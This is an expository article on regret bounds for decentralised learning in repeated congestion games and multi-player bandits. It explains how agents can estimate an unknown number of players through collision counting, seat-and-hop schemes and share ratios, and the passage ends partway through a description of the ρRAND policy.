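# Regret bounds for decentralised learning in repeated congestion games with unknown numbers of players

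## What are the agents trying to learn, and what does regret measure?

In a congestion game, each agent's payoff depends on which resource it picks and how many others pick the same one. In the repeated, decentralised form, N agents choose among K resources for T rounds. They do not know at the start what the resources are worth, they cannot exchange messages, and in many versions they do not know how many agents there are. Each agent has to learn which resources are good from its own payoffs, which also depend on the other agents' choices. Regret is the usual measure of how much reward the agents lose through this ignorance, over all rounds, compared with the best allocation of agents to resources. A regret bound is a proven limit on that loss in terms of T, N, K and the values of the resources.

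With a single agent, this is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the basic protocol. In each round the agent picks one of K options and receives a random reward whose distribution depends only on that option. It doesn't see the rewards of the other options, so it has to split its time between exploring (trying options to learn about them) and exploiting (using the one that looks best). Much of the work on several agents is called multi-player bandits, where agents are "players" and resources are "arms".

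The original motivation was radio. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) describes small networked devices that share a few unlicensed channels and cannot listen before they transmit. A device picks a channel, sends its message and waits for an acknowledgement from the base station. If two devices send on the same channel at once, both can lose their messages. The survey also reports a field trial by Moy and Besson in Rennes, where a device running a standard bandit algorithm chose among three channels near 868 MHz. Within 129 transmissions, its success rate was twice that of devices choosing at random.

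Servers are the other common setting. Leshem, Krishnamurthy and Boyarski (2024), in *Distributed learning in congested environments with partial information*, consider servers that differ in processors, memory and network links, so one that suits one agent may suit another badly. Agents on the same server take turns and share its capacity.

### The game

In round t, agent j picks resource $a_j(t)$, and the load $\ell_k(t)$ is the number of agents using resource k. When the load is $\ell$, each user of resource k receives an average payoff of $r_k(\ell)$, so an agent alone on the resource receives $\mu_k = r_k(1)$ on average. *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cui, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general definition in which an agent may pick several resources at once, as a driver picks all the roads along a route. Most results for unknown numbers of agents concern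 the simpler case in which each agent picks one resource per round.

Two payoff rules cover most of the literature, and *Distributed Learning in Multi-Armed Bandit with Multiple Players* (Liu and Zhao, 2009) already allowed for both. In the collision model, agents that pick the same resource all receive zero, so $r_k(\ell) = 0$ whenever $\ell \ge 2$. In the sharing model, they each receive part of the resource's value; with an equal split, $r_k(\ell) = \mu_k/\ell$. The collision model usually assumes that N is at most K, since otherwise some agents must collide or sit out. The sharing model still makes sense when agents far outnumber resources, the case Leshem and colleagues study.

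Values are homogeneous if a resource is worth the same to every agent and heterogeneous if its worth varies between agents, in which case $\mu_k$ needs a second index for the agent. With homogeneous values and collisions, the agents only have to occupy the N best resources, in any arrangement. The problem is much harder when values are heterogeneous, because it matters which agent gets which resource and no agent can see what a resource is worth to another.

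What an agent observes after each round matters as much as the payoff rule. Collision information is a signal, separate from the reward, that tells an agent whether it collided. Under reward-only feedback the agent sees only its own reward, and a zero on a radio channel may mean that the channel is bad or that another device was using it. In the sharing model, a payoff of 0.25 is similarly ambiguous, since it could come from a resource worth 1 split four ways or one worth 0.5 split two ways. Because an agent can ignore a signal, any regret guarantee under reward-only feedback also holds when agents have collision information, as *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018) points out. A guarantee that relies on collision information may not hold under reward-only feedback. Agents receive a richer signal in some papers, such as *Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player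 Multi-Armed Bandits* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), where each agent sees both its own share and the full reward of the resource it chose.

### Regret against the best allocation, and two selfish alternatives

Call an assignment of agents to resources an allocation, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$, and let its welfare $W(a)$ be the sum of all the agents' average payoffs. If $W^*$ is the highest welfare that any allocation reaches, then regret is

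$$R(T) = T\,W^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} W(a(t))\Big].$$

The expectation is over the randomness in the rewards and in the agents' choices. In the collision model with homogeneous values and N at most K, $W^*$ is the sum of the N largest values. This benchmark is demanding because it is the welfare that a planner who knows every value and places every agent would achieve.

The benchmark depends on the setting. If rewards change arbitrarily from round to round, no single allocation is best in every round, and *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (2026) compares the agents with the best fixed set of N distinct resources. If agents come and go, the number of resources worth occupying also changes. *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2025) therefore takes as many of the top resources in each round as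 there are active agents, and adds up their values over all rounds.

An agent that cares only about its own payoff would ask a different question, namely whether it would have done better by sticking to one resource. External regret answers it. Let $\ell_k^{-j}(t)$ count the agents other than j on resource k. Then

$$R_j^{\text{ext}}(T) = \max_{k}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r_k\big(\ell_k^{-j}(t)+1\big) - r_{a_j(t)}\big(\ell_{a_j(t)}(t)\big)\Big].$$

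The "+1" accounts for the load agent j itself would add. The comparison holds the other agents' choices fixed, although in a real game they might have reacted. For selfish agents, Xu and colleagues use a stricter version that compares the agent's choice in each round with the best choice for that round, so the maximum moves inside the sum.

Nash regret concerns the whole group's distance from a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Suppose that in round t the agents draw their resources from strategies $\pi(t)$, and let $V_j$ be agent j's expected payoff. Cui and colleagues define

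$$R^{\text{Nash}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{j}\Big[\max_{k} V_j\big(k,\pi_{-j}(t)\big) - V_j\big(\pi(t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{-j}(t)$ stands for everyone's strategy except j's. Each round contributes the most that any one agent could have gained by deviating. If this sum grows more slowly than T, the agents must have come close to an equilibrium in at least one round, though they need not have stayed there.

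Expected Nash regret is at least as large as any single agent's external regret, because the best reply in each round does at least as well as the best fixed choice. It can be much larger. For example, two agents might choose between two servers worth 1 each, split the value equally when they share a server, and cycle through all four combinations of choices. Each agent then averages 0.75 per round. Staying on either server throughout would also have averaged 0.75, so external regret is zero. But the agents share a server in half of the rounds, and in those rounds either could have gained 0.5 by moving. Nash regret therefore grows by an average of 0.25 per round as long as the cycle continues.

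### Four agents and two servers

Now let four agents share two servers worth 1 and 0.24, again with equal splitting. Only the loads matter, so there are five cases.

| Load on first / second server | Payoff of each user, first server | Payoff of each user, second server | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 0.25 | – | 1.00 |
| 3 / 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.24 |
| 2 / 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.24 |
| 1 / 3 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.24 |
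| 0 / 4 | – | 0.06 | 0.24 |

When all four agents use the first server, each gets 0.25 and would get 0.24 by moving, so nobody moves. In every other row, an agent on the second server would gain by switching to the first. The top row is therefore the only equilibrium in which agents do not randomise, and its welfare is 1. Any allocation that uses both servers has welfare 1.24. If all four agents stay on the first server for T rounds, each has zero external regret, the group has zero Nash regret, and regret against the best allocation is 0.24T.

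Nothing has gone wrong with the agents' learning here. They may know both values exactly. The trouble is that an agent moving to the second server would add 0.24 to the total, and would spread its old 0.25 among the three agents it left behind, but it collects only the 0.24. Cui and colleagues describe the general mechanism, a potential function that every congestion game has:

$$\Phi(a) = \sum_{k}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell_k} r_k(i).$$

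When one agent moves, $\Phi$ changes by exactly that agent's gain or loss. In the example, $\Phi$ is about 2.083 with all four agents on the first server and 2.073 after one leaves. The drop of 0.01 matches the leaving agent's loss, from 0.25 to 0.24. Moves that benefit the agent making them therefore raise $\Phi$, but an outcome that maximises $\Phi$ need not maximise W.

Regret can also be zero while external regret is positive. Suppose the agents take turns on the second server, with exactly one there each round. Each agent averages 0.31, better than the 0.25 of the equilibrium, and regret is zero. Yet each has an external regret of 0.0025 per round, because during its turn on the second server it could have received 0.25 on the first. An algorithm that drives every agent's external regret to zero would break up an arrangement that all four prefer.

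The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best welfare to the welfare at equilibrium. For equal splitting with homogeneous values, Xu and colleagues prove that it is at most $(N + \min\{K,N\} - 1)/N$. With four agents and two servers this bound is 1.25, so the example's 1.24 is nearly the worst case. Other payoff rules have no such bound. *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing* (2025) constructs a case in which all the selfish agents stay on one resource from the first round and barely explore the rest, and the ratio grows without limit as N and K grow. In *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2026), the ratio is also unbounded in general, but it is low when the resources have similar values.

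In the collision model with homogeneous positive values and N at most K, every equilibrium without randomisation puts the agents on the N best resources. An agent that collides earns nothing and would rather move to a free resource, and an agent on a mediocre resource would rather move to a better free one. Selfish and collective aims therefore coincide, at least on which resources the agents should end up using. This can fail when values are heterogeneous, because two agents may each hold the resource that the other needs, and neither can move alone without colliding.

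### Linear, square-root and logarithmic growth

If regret grows linearly, like the 0.24T above, the agents never improve and lose as much in the last round as in the first. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Liu and Zhao point out that all algorithms of this second kind reach the same long-run average reward, so that measure can't be used to distinguish them, even though the total reward they give up can differ by any amount. The table shows the regret for the usual growth rates, with a constant factor of 0.24 for linear growth and 1 for the others.

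| Regret | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24T | 240 | 240,000 |
| √T | 32 | 1,000 |
| log T | 7 | 14 |
| (log T)³ | 330 | 2,637 |

Logarithms here are natural. Making the game a thousand times longer multiplies square-root regret by about 32 but only doubles logarithmic regret. The last row shows why "polylogarithmic" bounds, meaning powers of log T, call for caution. These bounds are common in the sharing model, and they eventually fall below √T, but the cube of the logarithm does so only after about 24 million rounds. Most papers use the notation O(log T), which means "at most a constant times log T", and the constant may include large factors in N, K or the gap.

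### Why some logarithmic loss is unavoidable

Suppose a single agent chooses between two resources that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The gap, written Δ, is 0.1. After the agent has tried each resource a number of times, the better one will probably have the higher average reward. The chance that it doesn't shrinks exponentially with the number of tries but never reaches zero. If the agent permanently drops the better resource by mistake, it loses reward for the rest of the game. In a game ten times longer, that mistake loses ten times as much, so the agent needs to make it ten times less likely, which takes a fixed number of extra tries. The number of tries needed therefore grows logarithmically with the length of the game, T.

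Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, made this exact. They showed that an agent needs on the order of log T observations of an inferior option to be reasonably confident that it is not the best, and that it needs more when the option is closer to the best. Their theorem covers rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T whatever the true values are. Without that condition it would be false, because an agent that always picks the first resource has no regret when the first happens to be best. The logarithmic lower bound on regret also does not apply to an agent that knows the best resource's average value in advance, since such an agent can hold its regret to a constant, as Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) note in *Explore First, Exploit Next*. Having more agents does not remove the bound, because even a central planner would have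 to sample the inferior resources.

An agent can reach this floor, up to constants. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analyses a simple rule called UCB1. In each round, the agent adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\log t / s}$ to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total, where t is the current round and s is how often the agent has tried that option. An option's bonus grows slowly while it goes untried, so the agent eventually tries it again. For two options, regret after T rounds is at most $8(\log T)/\Delta$ plus a small constant. With Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, this bound is about 1,106, compared with a regret of 100,000 for always choosing the worse option.

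At a thousand rounds the same formula gives a bound of 553, which is true but useless, because always choosing the worse option would give a regret of only 100. Garivier and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond this formula. In any bandit problem, regret grows almost linearly at first, while the agent cannot yet tell the options apart, and logarithmically only in a final phase, when the agent is confirming what it already believes. They add that applications may often not reach the final phase, especially with many options.

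This is why a bound that depends on the gap differs from one that does not. As Δ shrinks, $(\log T)/\Delta$ grows without bound, but the true loss cannot, since picking the worse option in every round gives a loss of only ΔT. The hardest case is where the two expressions meet, at a gap of about $\sqrt{(\log T)/T}$, where both equal $\sqrt{T\log T}$. A gap-free bound has to cover that case, so it cannot be logarithmic. Garivier and colleagues restate the classical result that for every algorithm and every $T \ge K$, some problem forces a regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$. This is compatible with the logarithmic guarantee because that guarantee holds the values fixed as T grows, while the square-root one allows the worst values to be chosen for each T.

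With several agents, the gap compares whole allocations, and its definition varies between papers. Boursier and Perchet define it as the difference between $W^*$ and the next-highest welfare among collision-free assignments. Leshem and colleagues divide the difference between the best and second-best welfare by $2N$, where $N$ is the number of agents.

### What an algorithm may know in advance

Two papers can both announce logarithmic regret and differ a good deal in what they hand to the agents before the first round.

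- The horizon T is usually the least important item. Boursier and Perchet assume that agents know it and remark that this is not crucial; the agents in Leshem and colleagues' model do not know it and work in epochs of increasing length.
- The gap, or a lower bound on it, tells an agent how long to explore. This is a lot to ask, since the gap depends on the very values the agents are trying to learn. One of the rules that Auer and colleagues tested needs such a bound, and its performance fell off quickly when they tuned it badly.
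- Labels are distinct numbers from 1 to N, one per agent. With labels, agent j can head for the j-th best resource, or all the agents can rotate over the N best with different starting points, and nobody has to negotiate.
- A common clock means that the agents are synchronous: they start together and share a round counter. Signalling by collision, in which agents collide on purpose at agreed times to send bits, normally depends on one. Real devices may not have it. Boursier and Perchet mention a European radio band where each device may transmit at most 1% of the time.
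- The number of agents N may be known exactly, known only up to an upper bound, or unknown. *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits*, for instance, assumes that at most K/2 agents are ever active at once.

In the collision model, an error about N greatly reduces what the agents earn, and the loss per round does not shrink with time. Suppose three agents face resources worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, so that the best allocation earns 2.4 per round. If they believe there are two of them and keep to the two best resources, at least two agents collide in every round. Together they earn at most 0.9, so their regret is at least 1.5 per round. If they believe there are four of them and rotate over all four resources without colliding, they earn 2.025 per round on average, for a regret of 0.375. In both cases regret grows linearly, however accurately the agents have learned what each resource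 is worth.

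## How can an agent work out how many others there are?

An agent that cannot exchange messages has only its own record of rewards and, in some models, collisions. It can infer N from that record if all agents follow an agreed routine during the count, because the others then affect its rewards or collisions predictably. The number of rounds needed depends heavily on the routine. In the collision model with ten resources, four agents and a million rounds in total, one routine needs about 160 rounds and another needs thousands for the same reliability.

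### What a wrong count costs

Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, proposed a simple way for agents to spread out, called musical chairs. Each agent picks at random among the resources it believes to be the N best. If it collides, it picks again in the next round. Once it has a resource to itself, it stays there for good. The procedure needs the right N, and the effects of a wrong N are easy to work out in the collision model with homogeneous values.

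Number the resources from best to worst and let $\bar\mu_n$ be the average value of the n best. If all agents believe that there are M of them, and M is too high, they settle on a random N of the M best resources. They earn $N\bar\mu_M$ per round instead of $N\bar\mu_N$, so regret grows by

$$N(\bar\mu_N - \bar\mu_M)$$

per round. If they count one too few, N − 1 agents find seats and the last one never does. It keeps trying occupied resources, and each try also wipes out the reward of the agent sitting there. Regret then grows by

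$$\mu_N + \bar\mu_{N-1}$$

per round, which is the value of the resource nobody uses plus the average value of the one spoilt by the collision. In the earlier example of three agents and four resources, counting two costs 1.55 per round, compared with 0.375 for counting four.

Counting too low therefore usually adds more regret than counting too high, which adds almost none if the next resource is nearly as good as the others. But a count that is too low produces persistent collisions, which an agent can notice and act on, whereas agents that count too high stay on poor resources and observe nothing that would reveal the error.

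Even a single agent's miscount can make the outcome worse. If the agent counts one too many, it may settle on resource N + 1 while a better one stays empty. If it counts one too few, the others may fill every resource it tries.

A miscount lowers reward for the rest of the game, as permanently dropping the best resource by mistake does, so the probability of a miscount has to shrink like 1/T. Methods that rely on random play therefore need a number of rounds proportional to log T, even when their length at a fixed confidence level does not depend on T.

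### Measuring how often collisions happen

In the counting method of Rosenski and colleagues, all agents choose uniformly at random among the K resources for a while and record their collisions. Whichever resource an agent picks, each of the other N − 1 agents misses it with probability 1 − 1/K. The chance of a round without a collision is therefore

$$q = \left(1-\frac1K\right)^{N-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = 1 + \frac{\log q}{\log(1-1/K)}.$$

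The agent replaces q with the share of its rounds without collisions and rounds the resulting estimate of N to the nearest whole number. If every round had a collision, the logarithm is infinite and the agent takes N to be K.

With ten resources, q is 0.729 for four agents and 0.656 for five. When there are four, the rounding gives the right answer as long as the observed share lies between 0.692 and 0.768, so the share can be off by about 0.037. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of t independent observations between 0 and 1 is off by more than ε with probability at most $2e^{-2t\varepsilon^2}$. About 1,900 rounds are therefore enough for one agent to be right with 99% confidence, and about 2,400 are enough for all four to be right at once with that confidence.

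The general guarantee is much more cautious. Rosenski and colleagues prove that an error of up to 0.1/K is always harmless, and that

$$\frac{K^2\log(2/\delta)}{0.02}$$

rounds are therefore enough for an agent to count correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten resources and 99% confidence, that is about 26,500 rounds. Part of the difference is real, because the agent does not know in advance that N is small, and neighbouring counts are harder to tell apart when N is close to K. With ten agents on ten resources, the direct calculation gives about 6,700 rounds. The rest comes from rounding constants in the proof.

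The factor K² comes from how precisely an agent must estimate q. Adding one agent lowers q by q/K, and q is at least 1/e as long as N is at most K, so an agent estimating N must detect a difference of order 1/K. The error of an average shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, so t must be of order K².

The agents also sample the resources while they count. In the same analysis, learning which resources are best takes $16K\log(4K^2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, where ε is a known lower bound on the difference in value between resources N and N + 1. With ten resources and 99% confidence, this is longer than the counting requirement whenever ε is below about a quarter, so counting adds no rounds in that range. However, it requires the agents to keep choosing at random, and with four agents on ten resources, each loses 27% of its rounds to collisions while they do so.

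The method also requires collision information and an N that stays fixed during the count. If an agent leaves halfway through, the average corresponds to neither the old number nor the new one.

### Raising the count when collisions pile up

An agent can also start with a low estimate and correct it during play. Anandkumar, Michael and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed Algorithms for Learning and Cognitive Medium Access with Logarithmic Regret*, studied radio devices that use channels when their licensed users are silent. Each device begins by assuming that it is alone. It targets one of the $\hat N$ channels that look best to it, where $\hat N$ is its current estimate of the number of devices, and after a collision it picks a new target from them at random. It tallies its collisions on those channels, and when the tally passes a threshold, it raises $\hat N$ by one and starts a new tally.

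One collision proves that there are at least two agents, so the first threshold can be 1. Later thresholds are harder to choose, because agents with the right count also collide. Two of them may rank the resources differently and aim for the same one, and they then need time to spread out again. Anandkumar and colleagues show that the expected number of rounds in which any agent has the top of its ranking wrong grows only as log T, and that each run of such rounds is followed by a limited number of further collisions on average. They therefore let the thresholds grow slightly faster than log T, for example as log T · log log T. As T grows, the chance that ordinary collisions push an agent with the correct count over its threshold goes to zero. If every agent's count is too low, collisions continue until some agent exceeds its threshold, because N agents cannot share fewer than N resources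 without colliding.

These collisions add to the regret. If no agent overestimates the number of agents, the number of collisions on the best resources is at most N² times the largest threshold, a bound that grows slightly faster than log T. The agents need to know the horizon T to set the thresholds. If they don't know it, they can guess a horizon, restart with double the guess when it runs out, and discard the old estimates each time.

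An agent never lowers its count, so agents start with a low one and are slow to raise it. Not every agent's count has to reach N. An agent alone on the best resource may keep a count of two when there are three agents, which does no harm if the other two have settled on the second- and third-best resources.

The guarantee holds only in the limit, and T may have to be enormous before it applies. For a single pair of resources whose values differ by 0.1, the bound on the number of misranked rounds is about 800 log T. A threshold of log T · log log T is larger than that only when log log T exceeds 800. At a million rounds, the threshold is 36 and the bound is about 11,000. The agents may well do better than the bound, but the theorem does not rule out a permanent overcount at any practical horizon. Multiplying the threshold by a large constant would help, but the right constant depends on the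 gaps between resources, which the agents don't know. Rosenski and colleagues call the guarantees "rather vague", which seems fair.

### Taking seats and then hopping

Estimating N from an average is wasteful if the agents can arrange to collide with each other exactly once. In *SIC*, Boursier and Perchet (2018) arrange this at the start of their SIC-MMAB algorithm, which later uses collisions to send data.

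The agents first play musical chairs on all K resources, regardless of their rewards: each agent picks resources at random until it has one to itself, then stays there. In every round at least one resource is free of other agents, so an agent that hasn't settled does so with probability at least 1/K. After $T_0$ rounds, the probability that any agent hasn't settled is at most $Ne^{-T_0/K}$. Boursier and Perchet set $T_0$ to K log T, rounded up, which makes this probability at most N/T.

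Every agent now has a different resource, whose index k is its seat number. It stays there for 2k rounds, then hops to k + 1, k + 2 and so on, returning to resource 1 after resource K, until 2K rounds have passed since the seating ended. Take two agents with seats k < k′. The first starts hopping after round 2k and reaches seat k′ in round k + k′. The second is still there, since it stays through round 2k′. Once both are hopping, they stay k′ − k places apart and never meet again.

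Each agent therefore collides with every other agent exactly once, so N is its number of collisions plus one. The agent also learns its place in the order, because collisions while it waits come from agents with lower seats and collisions while it hops come from agents with higher ones. Boursier and Perchet give the example of three agents on seats 2, 5 and 7. With ten resources, they collide as follows.

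| Seat | Waits through round | Collides while waiting | Collides while hopping | Count | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | – | rounds 7 and 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | round 7 | round 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 14 | rounds 9 and 12 | – | 3 | 3 |

The ranks are the distinct labels that some other algorithms simply assume.

The whole procedure takes about K log T + 2K rounds. With ten resources and a horizon of a million rounds, that is 159 rounds, and if there are four agents, the probability of failure is at most four in a million. Measuring collision frequency to the same standard takes about 5,200 rounds by the direct calculation and about 72,500 by the general formula. The saving comes from the second stage, which is deterministic. Each collision in it corresponds to one agent, so agents can count collisions without waiting for an average to converge.

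This precision depends on a common clock. Suppose the agent on seat 5 runs two rounds behind the agent on seat 7. The delayed agent reaches resource 7 in round 14, just before the other leaves. The two then hop in step and collide in every round from 14 to 20, so each counts the other as seven agents. Boursier and Perchet acknowledge that synchronisation is unrealistic for radios, which do not all start transmitting at the same moment.

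### Comparing shares of a crowded resource

In the sharing model, an agent without a collision signal sees only noisy payoffs, and a low payoff can result from a poor resource or from many agents using it. Leshem and colleagues distinguish these causes by having the agents use the same resource in two different ways.

First, everybody uses resource 1 for a block of rounds. An agent to whom the resource is worth μ receives μ/N on average. In a second block, each agent joins with probability 1/2 in every round and otherwise sits out. An agent that joins meets a random number i of the other N − 1 agents, so its average share is

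$$\mu\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{1}{i+1}\binom{N-1}{i}2^{-(N-1)} = \frac{2\mu}{N}\left(1-2^{-N}\right).$$

To get the right-hand side, replace $\frac{1}{i+1}\binom{N-1}{i}$ with $\frac1N\binom{N}{i+1}$. The sum then runs over all the ways of choosing at least one agent out of N, and there are $2^N - 1$ of them. Dividing the second average by the first gives

$$\text{ratio} = 2\left(1-2^{-N}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = -\log_2\left(1-\frac{\text{ratio}}{2}\right).$$

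The value μ cancels, so the method works even if the resource is worth something different to each agent.

But the ratio is close to 2 once there are more than a few agents. It is 1.875 for four agents and 1.9375 for five, and the ratios for N and N + 1 differ by only $2^{-N}$. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples, so the number of samples needed to tell N agents from N + 1 grows roughly as $4^N$.

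The proof requires each average to be accurate to within a fraction $2^{-N-4}$ of its true value. With a resource worth 1 and the noise variance of 0.1 that Leshem and colleagues use in their simulations, the bound in the proof gives about 1.1 million samples to estimate the first average at 99% confidence for four agents, and about 28 billion for ten. The bound is loose, and a direct calculation of the spread of the two averages suggests that blocks of roughly 40,000 rounds would be enough for four agents, but the number of rounds needed still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

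The algorithm works in epochs, and by the end of epoch j an agent has collected j(j + 1)/2 samples of the first average. Collecting 40,000 samples therefore takes about 280 epochs, and the last epoch alone contains more than $2^{280}$ rounds. The simulations avoid this by making the estimation blocks 500 times longer. The number of samples needed does not change the rate at which the regret bound grows with T, since N stays fixed as T grows, but it makes the constant enormous.

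A wrong count has a different effect here than in the collision model. The agent estimates what a resource would yield to a single user by multiplying its share at full load by its count. With four agents on a resource worth 1, an agent that counts five estimates the value at 1.25. It overestimates every other resource by the same 25%, so it still ranks them correctly, but it misjudges how many agents are using each one. If it later shares the resource with one other agent, it receives 0.5, which is closer to the 0.42 it expects with three users than to the 0.63 it expects with two. The algorithm uses these load estimates when the agents negotiate over resources, and the regret analysis treats any epoch with a wrong count as a failure.

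### Where the exponential cost comes from

Leshem and colleagues also derive the average share for a general joining probability p. For an agent that joins, it is

$$\mu\,\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{pN}.$$

They use it only with p = 1/2, but it allows a further deduction. Dividing by the full-load share μ/N gives a ratio of $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$. Going from N to N + 1 agents raises this ratio by

$$\frac{(1-p)^N-(1-p)^{N+1}}{p} = (1-p)^N.$$

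This equals the earlier $2^{-N}$ when p = 1/2, and stays between 0.25 and 0.37 for two or more agents when p = 1/N.

| Agents (N) | Difference in ratio from N + 1, p = 1/2 | Difference in ratio from N + 1, p = 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.36 |

The exponential number of rounds therefore comes from choosing p = 1/2, not from the problem itself. When half the agents join on average, one more agent hardly changes the ratio of an agent's share to its share at full load. A smaller p still takes many rounds, because agents join less often and the ratio, now of order N, has to be measured to within a fixed error. A rough calculation puts the number of rounds at order $N^4$ for fixed noise and a fixed resource value, far below $4^N$ for large N.

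Setting p to 1/N would require knowing N, but any value between 1/(2N) and 1/N is good enough. If there are two or more agents, the ratios for neighbouring counts differ by at least a quarter in this range. The agents could try 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on according to a schedule fixed in advance, and one of these values always falls within the range. As long as p is much too large, the ratio stays close to 1/p, so an agent can tell that it should wait for a smaller value.

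The collision-frequency method avoids the same problem because each agent picks a given resource with probability 1/K, and N is at most K. If many agents crowded onto two resources, they would collide in nearly every round, and telling N from N + 1 would again take exponentially many rounds.

### Reaching the best resources without a count

In the collision model with homogeneous values, agents need N only to find the cutoff between the good resources and the rest. *Multi-Player Bandits* (Hanawal and Darak, 2018) presents a method called trekking, in which agents find this cutoff by colliding with each other.

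The learning phase resembles the start of SIC-MMAB. Agents pick at random until they have a resource to themselves, then hop through all K resources in sequence, sampling each one. Once everyone is hopping, there are no more collisions. At the end of the phase, each agent ranks the resources and treats the one it is on as its reserved resource.

The agent then tries to move up. An agent whose reserved resource has rank i plays the resource of rank i − 1 for i − 1 rounds. If it has no collisions, it reserves that resource instead and tries the next one up. If it collides, it goes back to its reserved resource and stays there permanently. An agent that reaches the best resource also stays there.

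Suppose three agents start on the resources ranked 2, 5 and 7. The first moves to the best resource after one round. The second moves up through ranks 4, 3 and 2, collides with the first when it tries rank 1, and returns to rank 2. The third moves up to rank 3, collides when it tries rank 2, and returns to rank 3. After 20 rounds they occupy the three best resources, but none has learned that there are three agents.

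The waiting times prevent two agents from claiming the same resource. An agent on rank 2 needs one round to test the best resource and, if it finds that resource taken, another to come back. During those two rounds, an agent arriving from rank 3 must not conclude that rank 2 is free. The same reasoning applies further down the ranking, where agents have to wait longer.

With N agents, the climb takes at most $(K^2-(N-1)^2)/2 + 1$ rounds, which is 49 for three agents and ten resources. Each agent suffers at most two collisions during the climb. Hanawal and Darak calculate that musical chairs incurs at least 12.5K times as many while counting. Their calculation uses the long counting phase in the general guarantee of Rosenski and colleagues, so some of the difference reflects loose constants. But when Hanawal and Darak simulated both algorithms with ten resources and the same 3,000-round learning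 phase, trekking still had far fewer collisions, and its advantage grew with the number of agents.

Trekking relies on the agents ranking the resources in nearly the same order. If values differ between agents, "one step up" means something different to each agent, and a collision no longer marks the edge of the occupied set.

### Knowing an upper bound on N

In the collision model, an agent that doesn't know N usually still knows that N is at most K. How much this helps depends on where the algorithm uses the bound.

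If an agent needs the number of agents, N, only to set the length of a phase, it can use the number of resources, K, instead, and the phase becomes only slightly longer. Hanawal and Darak's formula for the length of the hopping part of the learning phase contains log(4KN/δ), and they replace N with K because the agents don't know N. With four agents, ten resources and 99% confidence, this makes that part about 9% longer. Rosenski and colleagues make the same substitution.

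Anandkumar and colleagues note, however, that regret grows linearly if agents use K in place of N when choosing resources, because they keep visiting resources that they should avoid. Their simulations use nine channels with values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Four agents that settled at random among all nine would earn 2 per round on average, while the best four channels pay 3. A bound of five would reduce the loss to 0.2 per round, but the loss would continue indefinitely.

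In the sharing model, N can exceed K by any amount, so the number of resources does not limit the number of agents. Leshem and colleagues assume no bound on N, which they say is why their estimation phases have to keep getting longer. Even a loose bound would make counting easier. If the agents knew there were at most 20 of them, they could join with probability 1/20, and the ratios for four and five agents would differ by 0.81 instead of 0.06.

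## Which algorithms first reached logarithmic regret without messages?

Liu and Zhao in 2009 and Anandkumar and colleagues in 2010 independently gave the first algorithms with logarithmic regret without messages, for the collision model with homogeneous values, provided that every agent knows N. Most later work tried to remove that condition but usually required another, most often a lower bound on the gap.

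In both papers, an agent observes whether it collided and what reward its resource would have given without a collision. An agent that collides therefore loses reward but still learns as much about the resource. This feedback fits a radio that listens for licensed users before transmitting, since it finds out whether the channel is free before another device can interfere with its message.

### Taking turns on the best resources

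Liu and Zhao's method, time-division fair sharing, has the agents rotate through the N best resources, each starting at a different one. With two agents, one aims for the best resource in odd rounds and the second-best in even rounds, and the other does the opposite. If both knew the ranking, they would never collide.

The agents have to learn the ranking while they rotate. With two agents, the first runs a single-agent bandit algorithm on all K resources in odd rounds. In even rounds, it sets aside the resource it has just played and runs the algorithm on the remaining K − 1. The best of these is the second-best overall, as long as the odd-round choice was right. Because the agent might set aside any of the K resources, it keeps a separate copy of the algorithm for each case. The number of copies grows quickly with the number of agents, N. With ten resources and four agents, each agent needs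 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 copies, which can all use the same observations.

An agent that misjudges the best resource then searches for the second-best in the wrong set, so one mistake can lead to others. Liu and Zhao show by induction that these mistakes remain rare. The agent picks the wrong resource as best in only about log T rounds, so its search for the second-best uses the right set in all but about log T rounds. Within that set, it also errs only about log T times. The same argument applies at each rank down to N. A good resource yields less reward than it should only when the agent due there is elsewhere or another agent also chooses it. Both events result from these mistakes, so total regret is logarithmic.

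Each agent draws one of the N possible offsets at random, plays one full rotation, and draws again if it has collided, so the agents don't have to agree on starting points beforehand. Two agents that agree on the ranking but share an offset separate with probability 1/2 at each new draw. The agents must know N exactly, but they don't need to know the horizon or the gap. They can use any single-agent algorithm with logarithmic regret, and different agents can use different ones.

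### Random ranks

Anandkumar and colleagues' policy, ρRAND, has each agent settle on one resource. Every agent computes a UCB1 score for each resource, which is the resource's average reward plus a bonus for having few observations. The agent also holds a random rank between 1 and N, and plays the resource with that rank in its list of scores. After a collision, it draws a new rank.

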